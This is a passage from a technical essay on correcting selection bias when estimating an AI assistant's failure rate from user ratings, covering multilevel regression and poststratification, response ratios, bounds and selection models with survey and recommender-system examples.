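| 1,000 | 22% to 28% |
| 10,000 | 24% to 26% |

Only the smallest sample gives an interval that reaches the true rate.

Surveys of covid vaccination in the United States went wrong in this way in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them with official counts of adults who had received a first dose. By May, a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 per wave was 14 points too high. Both had tiny margins of error. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4 points, and its intervals contained the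 official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey was not weighted by education or race, which explains part of its error, but the Census Bureau survey was weighted by both and was still far off.

To explain such errors, Bradley and colleagues use an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error of the sample mean = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the answer (not the ρ in the autoregressive prior), and σ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population. When the sample is a small part of the population, even a very small correlation causes a large error. The running example's coding cell has 300 ratings from 60,000 conversations, so a correlation of only 0.024 between failing and being rated produces an error of ten points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been as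 accurate as the Facebook survey in April 2021.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend the Facebook survey, arguing that it performs well for its intended goals. They object that Meng's correlation matters only for estimating a population average and that it doesn't account for respondents' wrong answers. A failure rate is a population average, so the first objection doesn't apply here. The second does, since a user rating an answer can press the wrong button or misjudge it.

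Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The survey chose its respondents to match American adults on traits such as sex and race, but before any weighting it still underestimated Donald Trump's vote. Among confirmed voters, the estimates for states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, were more than ten standard errors from the result, while those for some of the smallest states were within their intervals. Counting all respondents, California's 4,035 were worth about as much as 13 people chosen at random, and Wyoming's 88 about as much as 17. (Those figures include people who did not vote, which probably adds to the error.)

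Information from outside the survey did help. Chooi corrected the 2024 estimates using the average correlation between responding to the survey and voting for Trump in 2016. This cut the typical error across states from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had changed little in eight years and because the 2016 election had revealed the true vote.

### Checking how the model uses the ratings

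Even when selection within cells is ignorable, a model can give some combinations of variables too little influence. This is easier to check with raking, which gives every respondent an explicit weight. In *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Using Margins of Poststratifiers*, Pitts, Yomogida and colleagues describe raking as adjusting one variable at a time. For ratings, the analyst would adjust the weights to match each task's share of the log, then each language's share. Matching the languages upsets the match on tasks, so the analyst would repeat both steps until both variables match. The method needs only the separate totals for tasks and languages. Afterwards, the analyst can add up the weights for a combination, such as Portuguese coding conversations, and check whether the result matches its share of the log.

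A multilevel logistic regression has no fixed weights, since the effect of one rating on the estimate depends on the others. Giordano and colleagues offer a substitute, *locally equivalent weights*. The weight of rating i is

wᵢ = n × ∂(MRP estimate)/∂yᵢ,

or the rate at which the final estimate would change if that one rating changed slightly, multiplied by the number of ratings. For logistic regression, this is n times the covariance, across the posterior draws, between the log-odds of failure for conversation i and the failure rate of the population. The analyst already has those draws and doesn't need to fit the model again. Unlike raking weights, these weights can be negative, and they describe the model only for data close to the ratings observed.

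Giordano and colleagues reanalyzed the survey on married women's surnames, for which MRP had given 29% and raking 26%. They calculated a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for MRP and 2.1 for raking, which gave some women weights above 30. The MRP model had separate intercepts for age, education, state and decade of marriage. Its weights matched the population well on each of these variables, but not on the combination of having more than a bachelor's degree and having married most recently. Raking did match the population on that combination, although it had adjusted for education and decade of marriage separately, not jointly.

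The mismatch apparently didn't matter, even though 56% of the women in that group had kept their names, compared with 41% of the others. The model's average prediction for the group was correct to within 0.2 points, and when Giordano and colleagues added an intercept for the combination, the balance improved but the estimate barely changed. They also prove that a correctly specified logistic regression can leave its own variables unbalanced, so a mismatch is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove the estimate is wrong. In another example, on support for same-sex marriage, the weights predicted poorly how the estimate would respond to larger changes in the data.

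A company could run this check on every pair of task and language. Suppose Portuguese coding makes up 6% of the log, but its rated conversations carry only 2% of the weight in the MRP estimate. If the failure rate there rose by ten percentage points, the true overall rate would rise by 0.6 points, but the estimate would rise by only about 0.2. The analyst could compare the model's predictions for Portuguese coding with the ratings it received, and consider adding an intercept for the pair. But the check covers only variables that the log records for every conversation. If users in every cell rated failures more readily than successes, the estimate would be too high even if every pair's weight matched its share of the log.

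## Which variables the adjustment needs, and which a company's logs contain

MRP corrects for a difference between rated and unrated conversations only if its variables capture that difference. A company therefore needs to know which variables matter and whether its logs record them.

### When a variable removes bias

In the running example, adjusting for task lowered the estimate from 21% to 15%. For any set of cells, the size of the correction is

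raw share − poststratified estimate = Σ (nⱼ/n − Nⱼ/N) × pⱼ,

where nⱼ/n is cell j's share of the ratings, Nⱼ/N is its share of the conversations, and pⱼ is its share of thumbs-down. Coding contributes (0.3 − 0.6) × 10%, or −3 points. Writing contributes nothing, because it makes up 30% of both ratings and conversations. Advice contributes (0.4 − 0.1) × 30%, or 9 points, so the total is 6.

The sum is zero if every cell has the same share of the ratings as of the conversations. It is also zero if pⱼ is the same in every cell. A variable can therefore remove bias only if it is related to both rating and failure. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, also worked out what happens to the variance when the analyst weights cell averages without pooling them:

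| Relation to rating | Relation to failure | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Same | Same |
| Strong | Weak | Same | Higher |
| Weak | Strong | Same | Lower |
| Strong | Strong | Lower | Lower |

For example, if people on phones rate responses twice as often as people on computers, but the assistant fails both equally often, adjusting for device only makes the estimate noisier.

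Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Using leave-one-out cross-validation in a multilevel regression and poststratification workflow*, tested the same four kinds of variable in MRP. They simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people, drew 1,000 people from each, and fitted all 15 models that use at least one of the variables. For the population average, the model with only the variable strongly related to both response and outcome did almost as well as the model with all four. For small groups, the variable related only to the outcome also mattered, since models without it did much worse on the groups it defined.

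Cross-validation, which scores a model on how well it predicts respondents it has not seen, did not reveal this. The score was slightly better with the variable related only to the outcome than with the one related to both. A company that keeps whichever variables best predict a thumbs-down could make the same mistake. It should also use the log to check how much the share of rated conversations varies with each variable.

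Adjustment can also make an estimate worse. Si splits the error of the raw share into A, which comes from the wrong mix of cells, and B, which comes from selection inside the cells. Poststratification removes A and leaves B. This helps if A and B have the same sign, or if A is more than twice as large as B. Otherwise the two errors partly cancel, and removing A makes the total error larger. For instance, if satisfied users were more likely to leave ratings, the share of thumbs-down might be four points too low in every task. The raw share would then be 17%, two points above the true 15%, and adjusting for task would lower it to 11%, four points below.

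### Variables against methods in opt-in polls

Surveys whose answers researchers can check show most clearly how much the choice of variables matters. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* used more than 30,000 interviews from June and July 2016 with members of three companies' opt-in panels. It compared the answers to 24 questions with results from high-quality federal surveys. The unweighted estimates were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

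Adjusting for age, sex, race, education and region removed just under one point of this error. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and whether the respondent was an evangelical Christian removed another 1.4. Replacing raking with more complex methods never removed more than another 0.3. No combination of variables and methods brought the average error below 6 points. Larger samples hardly helped. With raking on all nine variables, the error was 6.3 points for both 2,000 and 8,000 interviews, although the margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5.

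The political variables helped most on the questions they were related to. On political engagement, which includes voting, the raw error averaged 22.3 points. Adjusting for demographic variables removed 2.9 points, and adjusting for all nine variables removed 11.7. On personal finances, adjustment increased the error. The respondents were poorer than the public but better educated, and Pew Research Center explains that giving educated respondents less weight made the sample poorer still. In Si's terms, A and B had opposite signs.

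That study did not include MRP, so Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* compared it with raking on the four questions with the largest raw errors: voting in 2012, voting in 2014, volunteering and using a tablet. Both methods used the same nine variables and samples of 2,000. They removed the same amount of bias for US adults as a whole, and each had a margin of error of about two points for voting in 2012.

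For Hispanics, however, MRP removed 12 points more bias than raking on voting in 2012, and 6 to 11 points more on the other three questions. The main reason was voter registration. In the sample for which Pew published results, registered voters were overrepresented by 17 points overall but by 36 points among Hispanics. Raking corrected the overall figure but left the share of registered voters among Hispanics 14 points too high. MRP used a population table with a count for each combination of ethnicity and registration, so it corrected both figures. It also had a smaller margin of error for Hispanics' voting in 2012, about 4 points compared with 7 for raking. But raking was more accurate for white people and for people with no more than a high school education.

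These results give a company that wants one overall failure rate a reason to look for better variables before refining the regression. They come from only four survey questions, but Si's work supports the same conclusion. Si re-examined a study in which MRP had done worse than other methods and found that the study's variables barely predicted the outcome, so the model pulled the cell estimates too far towards the overall mean.

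Si recommends giving priority to variables that predict the outcome, then to variables that predict response. The regression can also include each cell's estimated chance of being in the sample as a predictor. In Si's simulations, this improved estimates when the model left out interactions that affected the outcome. Even with this predictor, the 95% intervals for one age group contained the true value only 60% of the time. Pollsters who use opt-in samples need other surveys to help estimate the chance of being in the sample. A company can estimate it from its own logs by dividing the number of ratings in each cell by the number of conversations in that cell, though the result will be noisy in small cells.

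### What the log records

*MRP with Noncensus Variables*, a tutorial, shows that MRP can fail to correct a skewed sample when the population table lacks an important variable. The tutorial draws 5,000 people from a survey of about 60,000, with Democrats twice as likely to be chosen as Republicans. Support for letting employers exclude abortion from health insurance is 43.4% in the full survey and 38.9% in the skewed sample. MRP with only census variables gives 37.9%, which is less accurate than the raw figure. The census does not record party, so the tutorial uses a second, unskewed sample to estimate the number of Democrats, Republicans and independents in each cell of the table. With party added, MRP gives 41.7%.

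A company's logs already contain many of the counts that the adjustment needs. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had exact message totals for OpenAI's consumer plans, along with each user's account country, subscription plan, date of first use and self-reported age band. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) at Apple used similar records for a smartphone assistant, including the device type, operating system version, kind of task, time of day and number of days on which the user had recently been active. A company also knows which version of its model answered, and software can detect the language. All of this is available even for conversations that nobody rated.

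Even so, a log does not cover every conversation. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations to find out what people use ChatGPT for. They left out deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, and users who gave their age as under 18. They also left out logged-out users, because the dataset contained their messages only from March 2025. Such gaps matter if they are larger for some tasks than for others. If users deleted half of the advice conversations in the running example before the company counted them, the population table would contain 5,000 instead of 10,000, and the estimate would be 14.2% instead of 15%.

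Routine deletion causes the same problem when a company looks back at earlier months, especially if it keeps rated conversations for longer, as Anthropic does. The company can avoid this by labelling conversations before deleting them and storing only the counts. But if an analyst later wants to add a variable, such as whether the user asked for medical advice, the company cannot label the deleted conversations for it.

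Users don't state which task they are working on, so a company has to infer it from their messages, which introduces further errors. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model sort messages into topics. A commentary on their paper, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that they checked their classifiers on only 149 conversations. The people who labelled those conversations by topic agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some conversations belong to several topics, so no classifier can always pick a single correct one.

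Labelling errors undo part of the correction. Suppose a classifier mislabels a fifth of advice conversations as writing, equally often for rated and unrated conversations. The writing category then has 32,000 conversations and 380 ratings, 22.1% of them thumbs-down, and the overall estimate rises from 15% to about 15.5%. If the labels were completely random, the estimate would return to the uncorrected 21%.

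### What the log leaves out

Some of the most important differences between users, such as expertise, are not in the log. Suppose beginners hold half of the coding conversations and the assistant fails them 15% of the time, compared with 5% for experts. The failure rate for coding is still 10%. But if beginners rate 0.75% of their conversations and experts only 0.25%, there are 225 ratings from beginners and 75 from experts, and 12.5% of these 300 ratings are thumbs-down. The overall estimate becomes 16.5%. The company can't split the coding cell by expertise, because it can't count the beginners' conversations. Public records may help a little. Chatterji and colleagues used them to obtain employment and education categories, though only for a subset of users.

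The log also does not record how much depends on an answer. Conversations with a programmer working on a payment system and a student doing homework both count as coding, but the programmer may ask harder questions and have more reason to report a bad reply. The log does not record who can notice an error either, and users won't give a thumbs-down for an error they don't notice.

A fourth missing variable is how readily each user rates conversations. The company can look up how often a user has rated before, but if users rate about 2% of conversations, most people's records will contain few ratings or none. New users have no record, and the company may not be able to find one for someone who isn't logged in.

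### Users who left

Failures can also remove people from the data. Xiu and colleagues had people judge one randomly chosen interaction from each of about 14,000 users of the Apple assistant. After adjusting for device, task and past activity, they found that an unhelpful answer made users less likely to come back over the following days. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about a day and was no longer significant after about a week.

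They then calculated how departures could distort a survey of active users. In their example, 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely than satisfied ones to return in the next period. Without that difference, returning and re-engaged users would keep the total at 1,000 and the satisfied share at 60%. With it, the survey covers 600 satisfied users but only 280 dissatisfied ones instead of 400, so measured satisfaction rises to 68%.

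The 30-point gap is an assumption, about nine times the largest effect that Xiu and colleagues measured for a single unhelpful answer. With a gap of 3.2 points, the survey result would be 60.8%. Repeated failures could have a larger effect than one, but the study does not show that they add up to 30 points.

When ratings are given during a conversation, by contrast, a user who leaves for good after a failure still has that conversation in the log, and it counts in that month's population. The departure biases that month's estimate only if people who are about to leave are less likely to rate than others in the same cell. But departures also change the population in later months. New users who soon stopped using the assistant had worded their requests more unusually than those who stayed, and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to answer unusually worded requests unhelpfully. The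 users who stayed also learned to phrase their requests in ways that the assistant could handle. A company's failure rate could therefore fall without the assistant improving. MRP can estimate the rate only for conversations that took place, which excludes those that people gave up on having.

### Using the message that follows an answer

The variables discussed so far mostly describe the user or the request. The user's messages after the answer may be more useful, because they can reflect both whether the answer failed and whether the user feels like reacting.

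Researchers who estimate causal effects are usually wary of such variables. If they want to know how much a new model reduces cancellations, they shouldn't adjust for complaints, because the model may keep users partly by reducing complaints. Complaints are then a *mediator*, a variable on the path from cause to effect. Even using a mediator to fill in missing data can bias the estimated effect if the analyst builds it into the method inappropriately, according to simulations in *On the use of auxiliary variables in multiple imputation* (2026).

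This objection applies to estimates of causal effects, and a failure rate isn't one. The analyst is predicting whether unrated conversations failed and may use anything the log holds about them, including what happened after the answer. As with task or language, selection must be ignorable within each cell, meaning that whether a conversation was rated doesn't depend on whether it failed.

The coding conversations in the running example show how much this can help. Of the 60,000, 6,000 fail. Suppose half of the failures and 5% of the 54,000 successes draw a complaint in the user's next message. Suppose also that users rate 5% of the conversations with a complaint and 0.5% of the others, whatever the outcome. (These rates replace the earlier 0.5% for all coding conversations.)

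| Next message | Conversations | Failures | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Share of thumbs-down |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complaint | 5,700 | 3,000 | 150 | 135 | 52.6% |
| No complaint | 54,300 | 3,000 | 15 | 257 | 5.5% |
| All | 60,000 | 6,000 | 165 | 392 | 30% |

The raw share of thumbs-down is about 30%, three times the true rate. Adjusting for language or device would not help if complaints were equally common in every group. Weighting the two rows by their numbers of conversations gives

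(5,700 × 52.6% + 54,300 × 5.5%) / 60,000 = 10%.

The adjustment can work even when complaints are unreliable signs of failure. Here, nearly half of the complaints follow successful answers, and half of the failures lead to no complaint. The adjustment takes the failure rate for each kind of conversation from the ratings and the number of conversations of each kind from the log.

The calculation works because failure affects rating only through complaints. Across all coding conversations, users rate 2.75% of failures and about 0.7% of successes. Among conversations with a complaint, they rate failures and successes at the same rate, and the same is true among conversations without one. *In defense of MAR over latent ignorability (or latent MAR)* (2024) describes how a recorded variable can block a path by which an outcome would otherwise directly affect whether it is observed. The analyst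 cannot tell from the ratings whether complaints block that path completely. Some users may say nothing in the chat but press thumbs-down because the code failed. If users rated 1% of the failures without a complaint, instead of 0.5%, the adjusted estimate would be 14.5%.

Signals of this kind are fairly common in real logs. In the Google study, Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of each message that developers sent after an answer. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, so about 8% of interactions had a signal, while 0.6% had a thumbs rating. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to look for satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations. The model found one or the other in 12.8% of them, and dissatisfaction was more than twice as common as satisfaction.

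The signals are less reliable than a language setting or a timestamp. In the Google study, the model's label matched human judgment for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. Shi and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.50 between their model and human judges for dissatisfaction. In the coding example, if a classifier missed 15% of the complaints and made no other errors, the missed ones would be counted in the much larger group without complaints, even though they are rated more often than the rest of that group. The adjusted estimate would be 15.2%, which is much better than 30% but still about 50% above the true rate.

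Follow-up messages also depend on what the user asked for. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The model should therefore still include task and language. About a third of the conversations in the Google study had only one user message, so they had no follow-up to classify. The analyst can keep these conversations by making "no further message" a separate category, since the logs record whether each conversation had another message. That category includes both people who got what they needed and people who gave up. If one group rates more often than the other, the estimate for the category will be wrong.

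A complaint can also depend as much on the user as on the answer. Suppose half of the coding conversations come from outspoken users, who complain after 80% of failures and 9% of successes. The other half come from quiet users, who complain after 20% of failures and 1% of successes. The assistant fails both groups 10% of the time. Outspoken users rate 1% of their conversations and quiet users rate 0.2%, regardless of failures or complaints. The raw share of thumbs-down is then 10%, which matches the true failure rate because users are equally likely to rate failures and successes.

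Adjusting for complaints lowers the estimate to 7.9%. Among conversations without a complaint, the failures come mostly from quiet users, who seldom rate, so failures are underrepresented in the ratings. The adjustment creates a relation between rating and failure that didn't exist before. Splitting the cells by temperament as well would bring the estimate back to 10%, but a company can only guess at temperament from how often each user has complained or rated before.

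## When failures are likelier to be rated than successes

Adjusting for complaints works only to the extent that complaints explain why users are more likely to rate failures than successes. If complaints don't fully explain this, failed conversations are still more likely to be rated than successful ones in the same cell.

Morandi and Viswanathan use κ (kappa) for the *response ratio*, the share of failed conversations that users rate divided by the share of successful conversations they rate. This is not the kappa that measures agreement between labellers. If users rate 2.5% of failed coding conversations and 0.5% of successful ones, κ is 5 for coding. Selection is ignorable only when κ is 1.

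### How κ enters the ratings

Let p be the true failure rate in a cell and r the share of successful conversations that users rate. They then rate a share κr of the failures, so the cell's thumbs-down and thumbs-up are in the proportion pκr to (1 − p)r. The r cancels, which leaves

q/(1 − q) = κ × p/(1 − p),

where q is the share of thumbs-down. The odds of a thumbs-down among the ratings are κ times the true odds of failure. Solving for the failure rate gives

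p = q / (q + κ(1 − q)).

In the running example, suppose users still rate 0.5%, 1% and 4% of successful conversations in the three tasks, but κ is 5 everywhere:

| Task | Failures rated | Successes rated | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Share of thumbs-down | True failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 2.5% | 0.5% | 150 | 270 | 36% | 10% |
| Writing | 5% | 1% | 300 | 240 | 56% | 20% |
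| Personal advice | 20% | 4% | 600 | 280 | 68% | 30% |
| All | 7% | 0.9% | 1,050 | 790 | 57% | 15% |

The raw share of thumbs-down is 57%. Poststratification gives 0.6 × 35.7% + 0.3 × 55.6% + 0.1 × 68.2%, or 45%, which is three times the true rate. The 95% interval runs from about 42% to 48%.

Reweighting changes how much each cell counts but not the share of thumbs-down within it. Dividing the thumbs-down by 5 gives 30, 60 and 120, the numbers the company would have received under ignorable selection. That correction alone would lower the raw share from 57% only to 21%, because the ratings would still contain too many conversations about advice. The analyst needs both corrections to reach 15%.

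The regression doesn't reveal the problem either. The baseline absorbs the shared error, rising by log 5, from −1.48 to 0.13, so the model fits the ratings just as well as before. *Doubly robust* methods, which combine weighting with a regression and tolerate a mistake in either part, don't help. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) points out that they too assume the recorded variables explain selection entirely.

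### Why the ratings cannot reveal κ

For each cell, the company knows how many conversations there were, how many of them users rated and how many ratings were thumbs-down. Morandi and Viswanathan show that this yields two equations with three unknowns: the failure rate and the rating rates for failures and successes. All three rows below would produce 150 thumbs-down and 270 thumbs-up from the 60,000 coding conversations:

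| κ | Failure rate | Failures | Failures rated | Successes rated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35.7% | 21,429 | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 6,000 | 2.50% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 3,158 | 4.75% | 0.475% |

More ratings would make the two observed numbers more precise, but the analyst would still have to choose among the rows. Across all three tasks, the choice has a large effect:

| Assumed κ | Estimated failure rate |
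|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 8% |

If the analyst knew that κ was exactly 5, the margin of error from the limited number of ratings would be only about 1.4 points. Not knowing whether κ is 3 or 10 leaves a range of 14 points. Morandi and Viswanathan account for this uncertainty by giving κ a prior distribution, and a company can measure κ by auditing a random sample of conversations.

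### Which way users' opinions push the ratings

Recommender systems offer unusually direct evidence on whether people's opinion of an item affects whether they rate it, because researchers can ask users to rate items picked at random. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 study that did this with users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Each participant rated ten songs, drawn at random from a set of 1,000, on a scale from one to five. For 5,400 participants who had earlier chosen to rate at least ten songs from the same set, the researchers compared those earlier ratings with the new ones.

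Fours and fives were many times rarer among the randomly assigned songs than among the songs users had chosen to rate. Participants apparently applied the same standards to both groups, since the two ratings agreed well in the roughly 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song both ways. But LaunchCast let users influence what it played, so they mostly heard, and could rate, music they liked. Marlin and colleagues therefore say that the gap alone does not prove that opinion affects the decision to rate.

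They also asked participants about that decision directly, and 65% said that their opinion of a song did affect whether they rated it. The share who said they rated songs "very often" depended on how they felt about the song:

| Opinion of the song | Rate such songs very often |
|---|---:|
| Hate | 78% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Like | 73% |
| Love | 94% |

Listeners were more likely to rate songs they felt strongly about, and slightly more likely to rate songs they loved than songs they hated. If hating a song counts as a failure and loving it as a success, κ is a little below 1. These figures are self-reported, and LaunchCast listeners had an incentive that users of an AI assistant mostly lack, since a high rating could bring them more of the music they wanted. The figures don't carry over to AI assistants, but they are a good reason to doubt that κ is 1, and some reason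 to doubt that it is always above 1.

A large majority of thumbs-up ratings doesn't show whether failures are more or less likely to be rated than successes. Of the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined, 20.2% were thumbs-down. Ignoring differences between tasks, the failure rate would be about 5% if failures were five times as likely to be rated as successes (κ = 5), and about 34% if they were half as likely (κ = 0.5).

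### Bounds on the failure rate

An analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest failure rates consistent with the ratings without assuming a value for κ. In the unfavourable case, the company knows of 1,050 failures and 790 successes. The failure rate would be 1% if every unrated conversation succeeded and 99% if every one failed.

Manski and Molinari (2020) faced the same problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By April 6, 2020, only 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test, so researchers could infer almost nothing from the results alone about how many people had been infected. Manski and Molinari objected to the precise estimates others were publishing based on poorly justified assumptions. They preferred to make only assumptions they found credible and report the resulting range.

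Manski and Molinari's main assumption was that people who had been tested were infected at least as often as people who had not. This was credible because authorities generally required symptoms or contact with a known case before testing anyone. Under this assumption, the infection rate was between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. The ranges were wide partly because Manski and Molinari allowed for 10% to 40% of people who tested negative being infected.

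The equivalent assumption for ratings is that κ is at least 1 in every cell. No cell's failure rate can then exceed its share of thumbs-down, so the overall rate is at most 45%. The lower bound is still 1%, because κ could be very large. Also assuming that κ is at most 10 narrows the range to between 8% and 45%.

The assumption is weaker for ratings than it was for covid tests, because users can give a rating without suspecting a failure. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a habit of giving a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, which works against the assumption. If κ were 0.5 for coding, the 36% share of thumbs-down would correspond to a true failure rate of 53%, and 45% would no longer be a safe upper bound for the population.

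### Comparisons that survive a constant κ

In the table of ratings, the odds of a thumbs-down are 150/270 for coding and 300/240 for writing, so the *odds ratio* of writing to coding is 2.25. The true odds of failure are 1/9 and 1/4, and their ratio is also 2.25, because κ multiplies both odds and cancels in the ratio. The odds ratio is correct for any two cells with the same κ, even if the analyst doesn't know κ.

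Epidemiologists rely on this in *case-control studies*. To study a rare cancer, they may recruit most of the patients in a region but only a tiny fraction of the healthy population. The share of patients among the participants then doesn't reflect how common the cancer is. But the odds ratio between, say, smokers and non-smokers is still right, provided that any bias in recruiting smokers is the same for patients and healthy people.

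The same reasoning applies to comparing two versions of an assistant. Suppose a new version lowers the failure rate for coding from 10% to 8%. With κ at 5, the share of thumbs-down falls from 35.7% to 30.3%, a drop of 5.4 percentage points when the true drop is 2. The odds ratio between the versions is 0.78 for both the ratings and the true failure rates. When failures are fairly rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the failure rates, which is 0.80 here. If κ were 10 instead of 5, the same ratings would imply a fall from 5.3% to 4.2%, which is also about a fifth. The company can therefore report the relative improvement with some confidence, but not the number of failures it prevented.

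The cancellation is exact only within cells. The overall poststratified estimate averages over cells with different failure rates, so in the example its odds are 4.6 times the true odds instead of 5 times. Comparing versions cell by cell, or through the regression's coefficients, avoids this small error.

If κ differs between two cells, the observed odds ratio is the true one multiplied by the ratio of the two κs. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* gives an example from a health survey in which only some participants agreed to have their answers linked to insurance records. The odds ratio between smoking and having had a proctoscopic examination was 0.76 among those who agreed and 0.69 in the full data. A difference of about 10% in the response ratio between smokers and non-smokers would produce this gap. If selection had depended much more strongly on both smoking and the examination,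 the negative association could have become positive.

### What changes κ

Morandi and Viswanathan treat κ as a property of the feedback channel, so they assume it carries over to new versions of the model as long as the buttons stay the same. If the company redesigns the buttons so that a thumbs-down opens a form asking for an explanation, fewer dissatisfied users may bother to rate. κ would then fall, and the ratings would look better even though the assistant had not improved.

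However, κ can change while the buttons stay the same. After a news story about dangerous advice from chatbots, for example, users may become quicker to report bad answers. If κ rose from 5 to 6, the share of thumbs-down for coding would rise from 36% to 40%, as if the odds of failure had risen by a fifth.

A change in the mix of users can have the same effect. Suppose half of the coding conversations come from people with a κ of 9 and half from people with a κ of 1, and that the groups are otherwise alike. The cell's overall κ is then 5. If the first group grows to three quarters of the conversations, κ rises to 7 and the share of thumbs-down rises to 44%, even though neither group has changed how it rates and the assistant still fails 10% of the time.

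This makes long trends hard to interpret. In the Claude ratings, the odds of a thumbs-down fell by almost half between December 2024 and October 2025. If κ and the mix of tasks were stable, the odds of failure fell by as much. But if κ had halved, the ratings would look nearly the same even if the odds of failure had not changed.

Comparisons between two versions are safer when the company randomly assigns users to them during the same week. The two groups then contain similar people, who see the same buttons and the same news. κ can still differ if one version's failures annoy users more than the other's.

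### How much information the ratings contain

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls the correlation between being in the sample and having a particular answer the *data defect correlation*. It is the ρ in the identity that Bradley and colleagues used to explain the errors in the vaccine surveys. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is

ρ = (share of failures rated − share of successes rated) × √(p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f))),

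where p is now the failure rate of the whole population and f is the share of all conversations that users rate. In the unfavourable case, users rate 7% of failures, 0.93% of successes and 1.84% of all conversations, so ρ is 0.16.

Correlations far smaller than this can make estimates much less accurate. In an example based on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng supposes that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million, tell pollsters how they will vote. If 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else respond, ρ is about −0.005, and the poll is only as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng hopes that correlations of 0.1 or more are only a mathematical possibility.

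The size of an equally accurate random sample is the variance of a single random conversation divided by the squared error of the estimate. The variance is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. The raw share of thumbs-down is off by 42 points, a squared error of 0.177, so the 1,840 ratings are as accurate as a random sample of about 0.7 conversations. An analyst who read one random conversation and reported a failure rate of 100% if it failed and 0% if it didn't would have a smaller squared error on average. Poststratification reduces the error to 30 points, which raises the equivalent sample to about 1.4 conversations.

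These numbers are much lower than 790, the effective sample size of 1,000 ratings under ignorable selection. Kawano and colleagues explain that the usual effective sample size measures only how much unequal weights increase the variance, not any remaining selection bias.

A κ of 5 is an assumption, so it is worth seeing what smaller values do. The following limits apply to the poststratified estimate however many ratings the company collects at the same κ:

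| True κ | Poststratified estimate | Worth at most (random conversations) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 16.2% | 870 |
| 1.5 | 20.7% | 40 |
| 2 | 25.5% | 12 |
| 5 | 44.9% | 1.4 |

Even if users were only 10% more likely to rate a failure than a success, a million ratings would give a less accurate estimate of the failure rate than 900 randomly chosen conversations.

With 1,840 ratings, the poststratified estimate is about 19 standard errors too high. Chooi shows that this kind of discrepancy grows with the square root of the sample size if the response rate and the correlation stay fixed, so a hundred times as many conversations and ratings would raise it to about 190 standard errors.

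Meng's correlation can't be calculated from the ratings, for the same reason that κ can't. It is also a poor measure of whether users' rating habits have changed because, as Reinhart and Tibshirani note, it can rise without any change in how people enter the sample. If the failure rate for coding doubled to 20% while users went on rating 2.5% of failures and 0.5% of successes, ρ for coding would rise from 0.072 to 0.085, but κ would still be 5. Reinhart and Tibshirani also argue that a survey can still detect trends when its estimates of the level are biased. For ratings, this is true to the extent that κ stays constant.

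### Selection models

The economist James Heckman proposed modelling the outcome and the selection together. A standard application is wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. *Bayesian variable selection in sample selection models using spike-and-slab priors* writes the model as two equations. Adapted to ratings, they are

badness = β₀ + xβ + ε₁,

urge to rate = α₀ + wα + ε₂,

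where x and w are variables from the log, such as the task. A conversation fails if its badness is above zero, and the user rates it if the urge to rate is above zero. The model assumes that the two error terms follow a joint normal distribution. If their correlation is positive, conversations that are worse than the log would suggest also tend to attract more ratings than the log would suggest.

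When the outcome is a continuous quantity such as a wage, the analyst accounts for this correlation by adding a correction term to the ordinary regression. *In models we trust* shows that leaving the term out can bias a simple comparison of two groups. For a yes-or-no outcome such as failure, the analyst fits both equations jointly.

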